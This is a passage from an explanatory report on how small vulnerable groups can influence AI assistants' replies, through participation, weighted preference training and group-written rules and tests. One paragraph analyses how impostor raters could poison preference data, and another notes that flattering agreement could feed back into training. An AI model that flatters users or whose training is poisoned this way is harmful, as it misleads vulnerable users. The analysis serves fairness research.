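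A higher rung isn't always better for the people involved. Someone who has recovered from self-harm may be glad to spend an hour explaining what helped but not want to sit on a board for two years. The ladder also measures power rather than results, and the reviews of health research have not shown that more participation reliably makes people healthier.

### When one person speaks for another

Parents often speak for autistic people, as in the early biomarker research that involved only parents. They have real knowledge, particularly about children who don't speak, but they see distress from the outside. A mother might see only her autistic daughter's bruises, while the daughter, a grown woman, might explain that she hits herself when noise becomes unbearable and has no wish to die, so a suicide hotline would be the wrong answer. Parents can supply evidence about caring for an autistic child,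 but they aren't a substitute for autistic people. AASPIRE's advisory team on suicide risk includes non-speaking members, so lack of speech is not a sufficient reason to ask only the parents.

A parent who speaks for a minor may also be the person the minor is hiding something from. If a developer asks parents whether the assistant should alert them when their child mentions self-harm, many will presumably say yes. A teenager who has told nobody about her self-harm might say no, and might stop using an assistant that alerted her parents. Research with minors usually requires a parent's permission, which tends to exclude teenagers who keep their self-harm secret or whose parents are part of the problem. A panel recruited this way would probably understate teenagers' objections to alerting parents.

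People in crisis are in no state to compare answers, and it would be wrong to ask them. People who have recovered can reflect calmly, but they are not a random sample of those who were in crisis. Suppose that of 100 people in crisis, 40 want the hotline number at once and 60 want to talk first. If 30 people from each side recover and join a panel, the panel will split evenly, even though most of the original group wanted to talk first. Recovery can also change people's minds. A woman of 25 may be grateful that someone called her parents when she was 16, although she was furious at the time. Her case also raises the separate problem of what to do when people's preferences conflict with their welfare.

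Organized advocates are much easier to find than isolated users. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues observe in *Power to the People?* (2022) that invitations to participate typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. Arnstein cites a 1968 federal study that similarly found that participating residents came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class. Their approval of a plan was weak evidence of what unemployed or young people wanted. Yet an organization's members can remove its leaders, while a teenager whom a developer picks from its user base is accountable to no one. Isolated users can give valuable accounts of their own experience, but this lack of accountability weakens their claim to negotiate for others.

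Many people belong to several groups, and their needs may not be the sum of each group's needs. Peter and Devlin give the example that being both elderly and poor might make someone wary of authority in a way that neither does alone. Let w be how much a person values warmth in an answer, and let each label be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else:

w = w₀ + a × teenager + b × autistic + c × (teenager × autistic)

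A developer can estimate w₀, a and b using data from autistic adults, non-autistic adults and non-autistic teenagers. But the last product is zero for everyone in that data, so the developer can't learn anything about c without asking autistic teenagers. Smith and colleagues found that such overlaps between groups are common among disabled readers.

### Lot, organization or open call

Choosing people by lottery prevents a developer from picking those who agree with it, and it can reach people who belong to no organization. But a general lottery is nearly useless for a small group, because a panel of 40 people drawn from the whole population has only a one-in-three chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 1% of it. A lottery within the group would solve this, but it needs a list of members, which doesn't exist for groups such as teenagers who secretly self-harm.

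Organizations can find such people, keep up a relationship for years and bargain. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organized community and had money to hire their own technicians and lawyers. But the choice of organization may determine the answer, since an association of parents and an association of autistic adults could give a developer opposite advice. Professional bodies raise a different problem because they can provide evidence about a group without representing it. The American Psychological Association, for example, contributes developmental science and clinical expertise on young people through a partnership with OpenAI, but it doesn't represent teenagers.

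Anyone can answer an open call, including people no organization knows. Birhane and colleagues describe the Masakhane community's project on machine translation for African languages, which had more than 400 participants from over 20 countries. The project set no entry requirements, and participants voted on meeting agendas. But people with time and confidence are the most likely to respond to open calls, and a developer can't easily check whether someone who answers a call about self-harm has any experience of it.

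An open call is a good way to collect evidence, because one unexpected account can reveal a problem that nobody had considered. Negotiating terms requires an organization. A lottery works best when a decision needs authority, provided the group has enough seats to influence it.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that weak forms of participation can be worse than none, because they make a company's decisions look as if the community had approved them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation: unacknowledged work, such as labeling images to prove one is human; short-term consultation; and lasting partnerships that aim at justice. They argue that consultation easily becomes a performance, particularly when an approval process requires it. Birhane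 and colleagues point to a precedent in British colonial Africa, where administrators made their rule look participatory by governing through local chiefs.

In an experiment, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for its assistant. According to Suresh and colleagues, the developers kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public chose in its later models. A rule that matters greatly to people who self-harm but puzzles everyone else would be unlikely to get enough agreement to be kept.

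Suresh and colleagues go further and argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling". They say companies have little incentive to share control, and because these models are supposed to work everywhere, developers ask participants about abstractions. A teacher may have much more to say about a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether respect matters more than clarity.

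The second reason is less of an obstacle for answers about self-harm. A general-purpose assistant still gives the girl one answer, and people with relevant experience can judge it without a theory of what all assistants should do. The problem of incentives is harder. Suresh and colleagues link it partly to companies' lack of legal liability, which may be changing. Axios reports that in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harm, but they could also make companies more reluctant to show outsiders their failures.

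### Who controls the analysis in health research

Like companies, health researchers can keep control over work that involves socially excluded groups. *The Role of Power in Co‐Approaches to Health Research* (Miranda, Mead and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 reviews of such work. One review, of randomized trials that used community-based participatory research (CBPR) with marginalized populations, found that communities rarely helped to collect or analyze data. Another found that researchers controlled the process in photovoice, a method in which participants photograph their own lives, and it was unclear whether participants had any choice in what was analyzed or published. A third, of CBPR with sexual and gender minorities, found that communities did not choose the topics or questions, although sharing that choice is a basic principle of CBPR.

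Several reviews recommended advisory boards, but Miranda and colleagues could not tell how the boards' advice affected decisions. Only one review discussed the tendency to recruit people who already had some education and research experience. Rules meant to protect participants can also take power from them. In one review, consent forms classified care-home residents as vulnerable and determined when and how they could take part.

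Miranda and colleagues worked quickly and relied on what other reviews had recorded, so some communities may have had more control than the reports show. Still, if university researchers committed to sharing power often keep control of the analysis, a company with trade secrets is unlikely to do better without outside pressure. The American Indian nations that own their data and approve publications are in a stronger position, because researchers can't proceed without their permission.

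### Owning the data, or the model

The Māori community in New Zealand used the same kind of leverage. Over ten days in 2018, its members recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. According to Birhane and colleagues, they then refused to give companies the recordings and drew up rules requiring any technology built from them to directly benefit Māori people. A charity could similarly own a set of judgments about how AI assistants reply to messages about self-harm, license it to developers for a fixed period and refuse to renew the license. But its power would be limited, because a developer could hire other raters much more easily than it could find another source of fluent Māori speech.

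Peter and Devlin propose that communities own part of the model as well. A community would train a small add-on to a shared model and license it to companies, and could withdraw the add-on if it disliked how a company used it. Members who disagreed could split off and train their own. Withdrawing an add-on would have more effect than withdrawing data, because a company can switch off an add-on but can't easily remove one group's influence from a model it has already trained.

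Peter and Devlin's example is about characters in video games, where communities don't need to agree with one another. For chatbots that advise voters, they favor central oversight, partly because separate versions could trap people in echo chambers. They also acknowledge that many communities lack the money, time or expertise to train anything. Replies to self-harm are more like voter advice than game characters, because a distressed girl shouldn't have to know which of five community versions is safe.

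Suresh and colleagues suggest a middle layer between the general model and individual products, where nonprofits, advocacy groups or unions would maintain shared data, tests and rules for one field. In their medical example, patient organizations pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve software that transcribes appointments, and each clinic decides whether to use it. Mental health organizations could similarly maintain shared tests for replies about self-harm. Each group would then not have to negotiate with every developer separately, but a developer could still ignore the tests unless a contract, a customer or a law required them.

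### The case for leaving the last word elsewhere

Developers have a good claim to the final decision because someone has to answer for the result. Coyne notes that shifting decisions to raters can spread responsibility until nobody is accountable for a harmful answer. A volunteer panel can't compensate a bereaved family or correct a model overnight. Developers also have to settle conflicts between groups, such as when some users want warmth and others find it creepy. Arnstein lists further objections to community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and opportunistic leaders, and says they are "not to be taken lightly".

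Clinicians have seen many more cases than any one patient and can recognize an injury that needs treatment. Some already work with OpenAI to shape its behavior policy and test ChatGPT's responses. But professionals can misunderstand why people act as they do. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare checks, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. A psychiatrist could similarly misunderstand why a teenager avoids hotlines.

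Legislators have the best claim to decide questions that affect people's legal rights, such as whether to impose a duty to tell parents or the police. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organized by private companies can't replace democratic politics. A law would also apply to every developer, so a company that protected teenagers' privacy wouldn't lose worried parents to a competitor. But legislatures act slowly, and small vulnerable groups have few votes there too.

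A group can do more than advise even when someone else makes the final decision. In Philadelphia, a residents' organization held five of the eleven seats on the planning committee and received more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners. The city council kept the final veto, but no plan could reach it until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had negotiated their differences. A developer could accept the same rule for changes to its assistant's answers about self-harm. It would remain responsible for the outcome but couldn't release a change before addressing the partners' objections. Urgent corrections would need an exception, with a review afterwards, because a delay could also hurt someone.

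## How can a small group's preferences change fine-tuning?

A group that gains a say over an assistant's answers still has to get its preferences into the training. Standard fine-tuning pools everyone's judgments, so a small group has little effect on the result.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his coworkers stopped talking when he walked into the room. Answer A sympathizes and agrees that they were probably talking about him. Answer B mentions ordinary reasons for the silence and asks how he has been sleeping. General raters choose A 70% of the time because it sounds kinder. People who have lived through psychosis choose it only 10% of the time because they remember how that kind of agreement harmed them. These percentages are hypothetical and serve to show how each training method handles the same disagreement.

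### Why the majority's answer wins

If the group supplies 5% of the comparisons, A's share of the pooled choices is

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 10% = 67%

With general raters alone, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's reward 0.85 points above B's. Adding the group's choices narrows the gap to 0.71. A reward model trained only on the group's choices would put A's reward 2.20 points below B's.

Later steps can widen the majority's lead. If an assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, training leaves it giving A 67% of the time when β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, is 1, and 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. Combining votes before training also reduces the group's influence. If five people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 80% of the pairs instead of 67%.

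Recruiting a few more members hardly helps. Raising the group's share of the data from 1% to 5% lowers A's share from 69.4% to 67%. B wins only if the group supplies more than a third of the total weight. If the group makes up 5% of the raters, each member's choice would have to count more than 9.5 times as much as a non-member's.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A single reward model fitted to pooled data learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. It therefore serves a group worse the more that group's preferences differ from everyone else's and the smaller its share of the data is.

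They also tested a reward model on two groups of raters with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose slightly, from 66.8% to 71.6%.

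A developer could easily overlook such a failure. Chakraborty and colleagues' overall figures show the decline because they weight the two groups equally. If the test data had contained the same mix of raters as the training data, overall accuracy would have been about 69% whether the groups were the same size or one was ten times as large as the other.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a procedural failure because the training objective itself puts minority groups at a disadvantage. Better instructions or more careful raters would not remove that disadvantage.

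### How much should each judgment count?

A developer that counts some judgments more than others needs a reason for the weights it picks. It could weight groups by their share of the population, by how much they use the assistant, or by how much a bad answer harms them. Suppose each member of the group sends four times as many messages as another user, and a bad answer does a member ten times as much harm as it does another user.

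| Basis for the weights | Group's share of the weight | A's share of the weighted choices | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5% | 67% | 0.71 |
| Use | 17% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Severity of harm | 34% | 49% | −0.03 |
| Use and severity together | 68% | 29% | −0.88 |

Weighting preferences by population is the easiest approach to defend in public, because it counts everyone equally. But a small group always loses when most other people disagree with it, even if those people care little about the question.

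Weighting preferences by use reflects who receives the answers, but it would reduce older people's influence. It could also create a feedback loop. If agreeing with everything some people say keeps them talking for longer, they gain influence over the next model and may ask for more agreement.

Use also varies by subject. A group that sends 5% of all messages might send 40% of the messages about feeling watched or talked about. Weighting by use within that subject would bring A's share down to 46%, so B would win even if the developer made no judgment about harm. A developer that calculated one weight for the whole assistant would miss this difference and give the group extra influence over answers about recipes and spreadsheets for no good reason.

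Severity comes closest to the reason for worrying about vulnerable groups. Some general users will find B a bit patronizing, but A may strengthen a delusion in someone on the edge of psychosis. Nobody has measured whether the second harm is ten or a thousand times as bad as the first. The result depends on that number, since A would still win at nine times. Every group also has a reason to claim that its harms are severe, so the developer would need evidence from outside the group as well.

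Ordinary preference data can't supply that evidence. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the person felt or why. It also doesn't let people separate what they would like for themselves from what they think would be good for the public. A general rater who slightly prefers answer A might readily accept answer B after learning how A can harm someone else, but the comparison can't record that.

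### Giving some raters more weight

A developer can increase a group's influence by oversampling, which means collecting more comparisons from its members or repeating the ones it has. It can also leave the data alone and multiply each group's contribution during training. The reward model then minimizes

w₁ × (average error on general raters' choices) + w₂ × (average error on the group's choices)

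where the weights add up to 1 and the error on each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person preferred. Setting w₂ to 0.05 reproduces the ordinary pooled result. Setting it to 0.34 produces the narrow win for B in the table.

Repeating data and multiplying weights have nearly the same effect on average, and neither adds information. In a pool of 40 raters with two group members, large weights would magnify whatever those two people happened to think. There is a 19% chance that at least one of them would choose A, in which case A would win. Collecting new comparisons from more group members avoids this problem but costs more.

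Large weights also make training easier to manipulate. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no practical method can both represent everyone and resist manipulation, and that corrupting about 5% of the judgments could be enough to defeat a system built on broad feedback. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 50 who say they have experienced psychosis, and each of them counts ten times. If 25 of those 50, or 2.5% of the pool, were impostors who always chose A, A's share would rise from 49% to 65%.

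Sortition, the lottery that citizens' assemblies use to select members, is a more principled way to set weights. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied it to the preferences in the PRISM dataset. They set quotas to make panels resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm then found a lottery over the panels that met these quotas, giving the person least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

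They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel, here of 145 people, and trains only on its members' choices. The "soft panel" method keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by the chance of being selected:

total error = Σ πᵢ × Lᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the average error on that rater's choices. Because Lᵢ is an average, someone who judged 200 pairs has no more influence than an otherwise similar person who judged 20. Averaging would correct the imbalance in projects such as WebGPT, where five contractors produced about half of the data.

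Sana and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama model on the different sets of choices. They had GPT-5.2 use the 75 principles from Anthropic's experiment with the American public to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel version beat the version trained on everyone's unweighted choices 61.8% of the time, while the soft-panel version beat it only 52.0% of the time.

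Sana and colleagues proved that the soft panel's objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so better representation alone doesn't explain why the hard panel did so much better. They trained on a single hard panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The hard-panel model also trained repeatedly on a much smaller set of comparisons, which made it change more during training. Stopping its training early to allow for this did not alter the ranking.

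Sortition would do little for the man whose coworkers fell silent. None of the seven quotas covered disability or mental health. A quota that matched the population would give people who have lived through psychosis about 7 of the 145 seats, and A would still win 67% of the choices. The group would need 49 seats for B to win, and a developer that reserved that many would be deliberately favoring one part of the public rather than representing the whole. That may be justified, but the developer would need a reason other than the lottery.

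### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can aim to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If the assistant gives A in a share p of conversations, the share of people who get the answer they prefer is

general users: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

the group: 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

Raising p helps general users and hurts the group. The lower of the two figures is highest where they meet, at p = 0.5.

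| What the assistant does | General users satisfied | Group members satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 70% | 10% | 67% |
| Gives A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives B | 30% | 90% | 33% |
| Gives general users A and the group B | 70% | 90% | 71% |

Among 1,000 users, giving A half the time instead of always would satisfy 20 more members of the group but 190 fewer general users. For every person who gains, 9.5 lose, which is the same ratio as the extra weight the group needed to tie the vote. Worst-group training therefore automatically determines how much each person counts, based on how large the group is and how much it disagrees with everyone else, rather than on how badly anyone is hurt.

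A coin toss is also a poor compromise in this case. A man who is becoming psychotic would still get the harmful answer half the time, and if he asked twice he might get both answers. A third answer that 60% of each group liked would be better for both groups than the coin toss, so a developer should look for one before training on A and B.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, carries out this idea with a separate reward model for each group. It works without labels for who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In an experiment with 60 simulated raters, half from each of two groups, it had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

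The assistant's training then pursues the objective

maximize, over possible assistants, the minimum over groups of [average reward from that group's model − β × distance from the original assistant]

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the assistant to raise that score. Then it checks again, since a different group may now be lowest.

Grouping raters by their choices could spare people from disclosing a diagnosis. But the procedure finds the divisions that best explain those choices, and whether raters prefer long or short answers may explain far more of them than whether they have psychosis. A group that makes up 5% of raters could end up scattered across clusters based on other differences. Separating two equal groups with clearly different tastes is a much easier test of the method.

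In the comparison with the ten-to-one reward model, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the original assistant's 60.0% of the time by the smaller group's standards, while answers from ordinary training did so 45.1% of the time. The larger group did not lose out, with rates of 57.5% for MaxMin-RLHF and 55.1% for ordinary training. GPT-4 again judged the answers, on only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

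An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why one group could gain with so little loss to the other. In that experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted cheerful movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced cheerful but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was cheerful and short. The two groups cared about different things, so one answer could please both. In the coworker example, the groups want opposite things, so an assistant that treats them alike and can only answer A or B can't satisfy more than half of each group.

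Groups' rewards are also hard to compare because each group's zero point is arbitrary, and users' choices between answers don't show which zero point is right. If each group's rewards for A and B average zero, the worst-group rule gives A half the time, as before. If each group's favorite answer scores zero instead, the rule gives A only 28% of the time, because the small group's rewards for the two answers are further apart than the general users' are.

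### Letting the weights adjust themselves

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid comparing rewards by comparing errors instead. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The objective is

minimize, over possible assistants, the maximum over groups of [average DPO error on that group's choices]

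The algorithm takes a comparison from one group, measures the model's error on it, and raises that group's weight more when the error is larger. It rescales the weights so they add up to 1, then updates the model. Groups whose preferences the model keeps predicting badly gain more and more influence.

In the example, pooled training leaves an average error of 1.04 on the group's choices and 0.61 on the general raters'. If the model has to treat everyone alike, the algorithm raises the group's weight until both errors are 0.69 and A and B have equal rewards. The group then holds exactly a third of the weight, which is also the tipping point in the simple vote count.

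Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn that one group prefers A and the other B instead of treating everyone alike. The method mainly helps groups whose preferences are hard to learn. It can also prioritize the wrong group, because people who disagree with one another are harder to predict. Even a perfect model would have an average error of 0.61 on the general raters, who split 70 to 30, and 0.33 on the small group, which is nearly unanimous, so the general raters would count as worse off.

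The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma-2B model. The method reduced the error for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gaps between countries. In simulations, they compared it with a simpler approach, weighting groups to offset differences in size. Weighting helped when one group had less data, but it had no effect when two groups of equal size had different preferences. The researchers acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case can lower average performance, and they include a setting to adjust the balance between the two.

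Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three rules directly: averaging the groups' scores, using only the lowest score, and giving every group some weight but more to those with low scores in the past. Under the third rule, a group's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − past score) / 0.1)

with scores between 0 and 1. A group with a past score of 0.6 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.7, and the advantage shrinks as the lower group catches up.

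This adaptive rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. It also usually produced a higher average than using only the lowest score. When Llama ranked answers for American demographic groups, the adaptive rule achieved an average of 0.499 and a lowest score of 0.285, compared with 0.434 and 0.294 for the lowest-score rule. However, one small model had a higher average under the lowest-score rule on one task.

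The tests were not much like a conversation with a distressed person. They used multiple-choice survey questions, with another model's predictions in place of the groups' real answers. In one of the two tasks, the assistant also had to report how opinion was divided, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another. A single breakdown like this can come fairly close to many groups' views at once, but a reply to the man at work has to say something specific.

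In Srewa and colleagues' design, each group keeps its own preference data and returns only scores for the central model's answers. This would suit vulnerable groups well. A charity for people with psychosis, for example, could take part without handing its members' judgments to a company.

### A different answer for the group

The most attractive option, shown in the last row of the earlier table, is to give A to general users and B to the group. General users lose nothing, and the group's satisfaction rises from 10% to 90%. For this, the reward model takes the user's group as an additional input, so R(message, answer) becomes R(message, answer, group), and the assistant learns to maximize the reward for whichever group it is answering.

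A developer can train a separate reward model for each group or a single one that receives a group label. Separate models keep the majority's data from outweighing the minority's, but each has to learn everything from its own group's comparisons. A model with a label can learn shared preferences, such as for clear sentences, from everyone's data and use the group's data only where its preferences differ. That makes it the more practical choice for a small group, as long as the group's data is weighted heavily enough for the model to learn those differences.

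All of this depends on knowing during the conversation whether the man belongs to the group, which is hard. As with the plain style that some autistic people may prefer, a setting anyone could turn on would also reach the general users who want the group's answer, who make up 285 of every 1,000 users in this example.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in June 2026 that a developer can accommodate only a limited number of views in a single model, and that developers had not yet applied methods for plural preferences to broadly available models. The evidence for worst-group and conditional training therefore comes mostly from small models, surveys and simulated raters.

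### Models tuned on different people's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Some answers were offensive because the model that wrote them had no safety training.

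Ratings differed between groups, though less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Both percentages are differences in odds. If half of the women rated an answer at or above a given toxicity level, about 45% of comparable men would too. If half of the white participants rated it at or above a given level of emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would.

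The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

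So the choice of raters affects a model's behavior, but modestly. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

The scores also don't show which group got a better model, because they are GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness, not the participants'. Black participants might have found the model trained on their ratings more emotionally aware than the one trained on white participants' ratings, but nobody asked them to compare the two. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores in 85% of cases, which suggests the scores reflect the experts' standards. A study of people who have lived through psychosis would need to let them judge the finished models.

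Agreement within the groups was low, from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A divided group has much less influence on the result than the nearly unanimous one in the example. If its members chose A 40% of the time instead of 10%, they would need two thirds of the total weight, rather than one third, for B to win.

Ali and colleagues' clearest result concerns what to do with such disagreement. Raters gave differing scores about 85% of the time, and the researchers compared five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training data:

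| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Keep one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though, like majority voting, it leaves only one rating per answer. An average still reflects a lone objector's rating, which a majority vote discards. Having more data might explain part of the advantage of keeping every rating, since each answer had about three. The weak result from training only on unanimous answers is harder to interpret, because dropping every disputed answer left much less training data.

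Finer rating scales also helped. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for yes-or-no ratings, possibly because the finer scale records more about how strongly people feel. The researchers made the coarser ratings by merging categories of the five-point ones, and people might answer differently if offered only yes or no.

Keeping every rating is an easy first step for a small group, and it doesn't require knowing who the raters are. It stops majority voting from discarding the group's ratings before training begins, but it doesn't change the 67% in the example.

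### When disabled people's own data improved a system

In speech recognition, a disabled group has measurably improved a system with its own data. The Speech Accessibility Project, led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, collects recordings from people with five diagnoses that can make speech harder to understand: Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and stroke. According to IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible*, public collections of such speech totaled about 1,000 hours in 2023, less than a thirtieth of what was available for typical speech.

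Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* reports that one system's error rate was 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for people with Parkinson's. Fine-tuning on recordings from other people with the disease lowered the 36.3% to 23.7%. The training recordings came to 151 hours from 190 people, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024). The test used 42 speakers whose voices were not in the training data, so the system had learned something about the group rather than memorizing individual voices.

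The improvement removed about a third of the errors, but the system still made seven times as many as it did for typical speakers. More recordings and more researchers have helped since. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) shared its data with 22 teams in a competition that scored both word errors and whether the transcripts preserved the meaning. The winning system had a word error rate of about 8%, but it was tested on a broader range of speakers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Having the group's data did not guarantee success, since ten of the teams failed to beat a standard recognition system on word errors.

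The project's staff wrote out the correct transcript of each recording, so a majority could not outvote a speaker about which words he said. Preference training is harder, partly because there is no equivalent correct answer for what an assistant should tell a man who thinks his coworkers are talking about him.

A person with Parkinson's also sounds different in a recording, so a single model can learn to recognize both kinds of speech without anyone having to disclose a diagnosis. But two people can type the same sentence about their coworkers and need different answers.

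The closest parallel for assistants is therefore a task with a checkable answer, such as reading the dose on a blurred photo that a blind person has taken of a medicine bottle. Photos from a few hundred blind people could improve the system for other blind people without making it worse for sighted users. For the disputed answers, developers can still copy the project's testing method by leaving some members of the group out of the training and later asking them to compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

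## How can a group's judgments become written rules and tests?

Members of a vulnerable group can also help write the rules in a developer's behavior policy and the tests that check whether an assistant follows them. This may suit a small group better than rating answers. In the example of the man whose coworkers fell silent, people who had lived through psychosis needed more than a third of the total weight before their preferred answer won. But if a developer adopts the rule "Don't agree that people are plotting against a user without evidence", it applies to every conversation in which someone voices such a suspicion, however many people asked for the rule.

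Unlike a vote between two answers, a written rule can also include its reason, for example that agreement may strengthen a delusion. The reason helps a rater or a model apply the rule to situations nobody discussed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowd workers' unexplained choices.

However, broad rules leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. *C3AI* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. It also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a list of principles follows any particular one. A group therefore needs specific rules and a way to test whether a model follows them.

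### From a complaint to a test

Some assistants patronize people who mention a disability. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives the example of a Deaf user who asks about careers and receives a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. Suppose a group of Deaf people brings this complaint to a developer. The wording below is hypothetical, but most of the steps follow methods that researchers have used.

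| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Discussion | "I said I was Deaf, and it stopped answering my question." |
| Rule | The assistant should answer a disabled person's question as fully as anyone else's. |
| Reason | A shorter list of options can steer someone away from a career they could have had. |
| Training principle | Choose the response that answers as fully as it would if the user had not mentioned a disability. |
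| Training example | A Deaf student asks which careers use statistics. Answer A lists "jobs suitable for Deaf people", and answer B describes insurance, medical research and forecasting. The principle favors B. |
| Test | Ask 200 career questions with and without the words "I'm Deaf", and have Deaf judges pick the more useful answer in each pair. |

The judges should not know which answer came from which version of the question. If mentioning deafness made no difference, the answers to each version would win about half of the pairs, and their share would rarely fall outside 43% to 57% by chance. A 35% win rate for the answers to Deaf users would show that the problem remained. The judges should also give reasons, because a Deaf student may sometimes want a different answer, such as one that mentions interpreters.

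### Turning discussion into rules

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the early steps of this process with four groups that have faced marginalization in the United States. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), they held eight online focus groups with 44 people, recruited as women or as Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. None of the groups was specifically for disabled people or people in distress.

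Experts on hateful speech listed harmful themes for each group. The researchers then had a language model write conversations on those themes, playing both a hostile user and a chatbot. They selected conversations that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly offensive. Participants rated each conversation on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again.

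In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot replies that five years in industry mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that this answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Another wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell and to direct the user to someone who could.

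Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, a complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental toward the user. The two researchers kept rules that only one of them had noted and merged similar ones from different groups. Outside experts then checked the rules against what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues compared the final 38 rules with published rules for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows part of the comparison. A rule that fits several categories is counted once in each.

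| Type of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Admit uncertainty and don't presume | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

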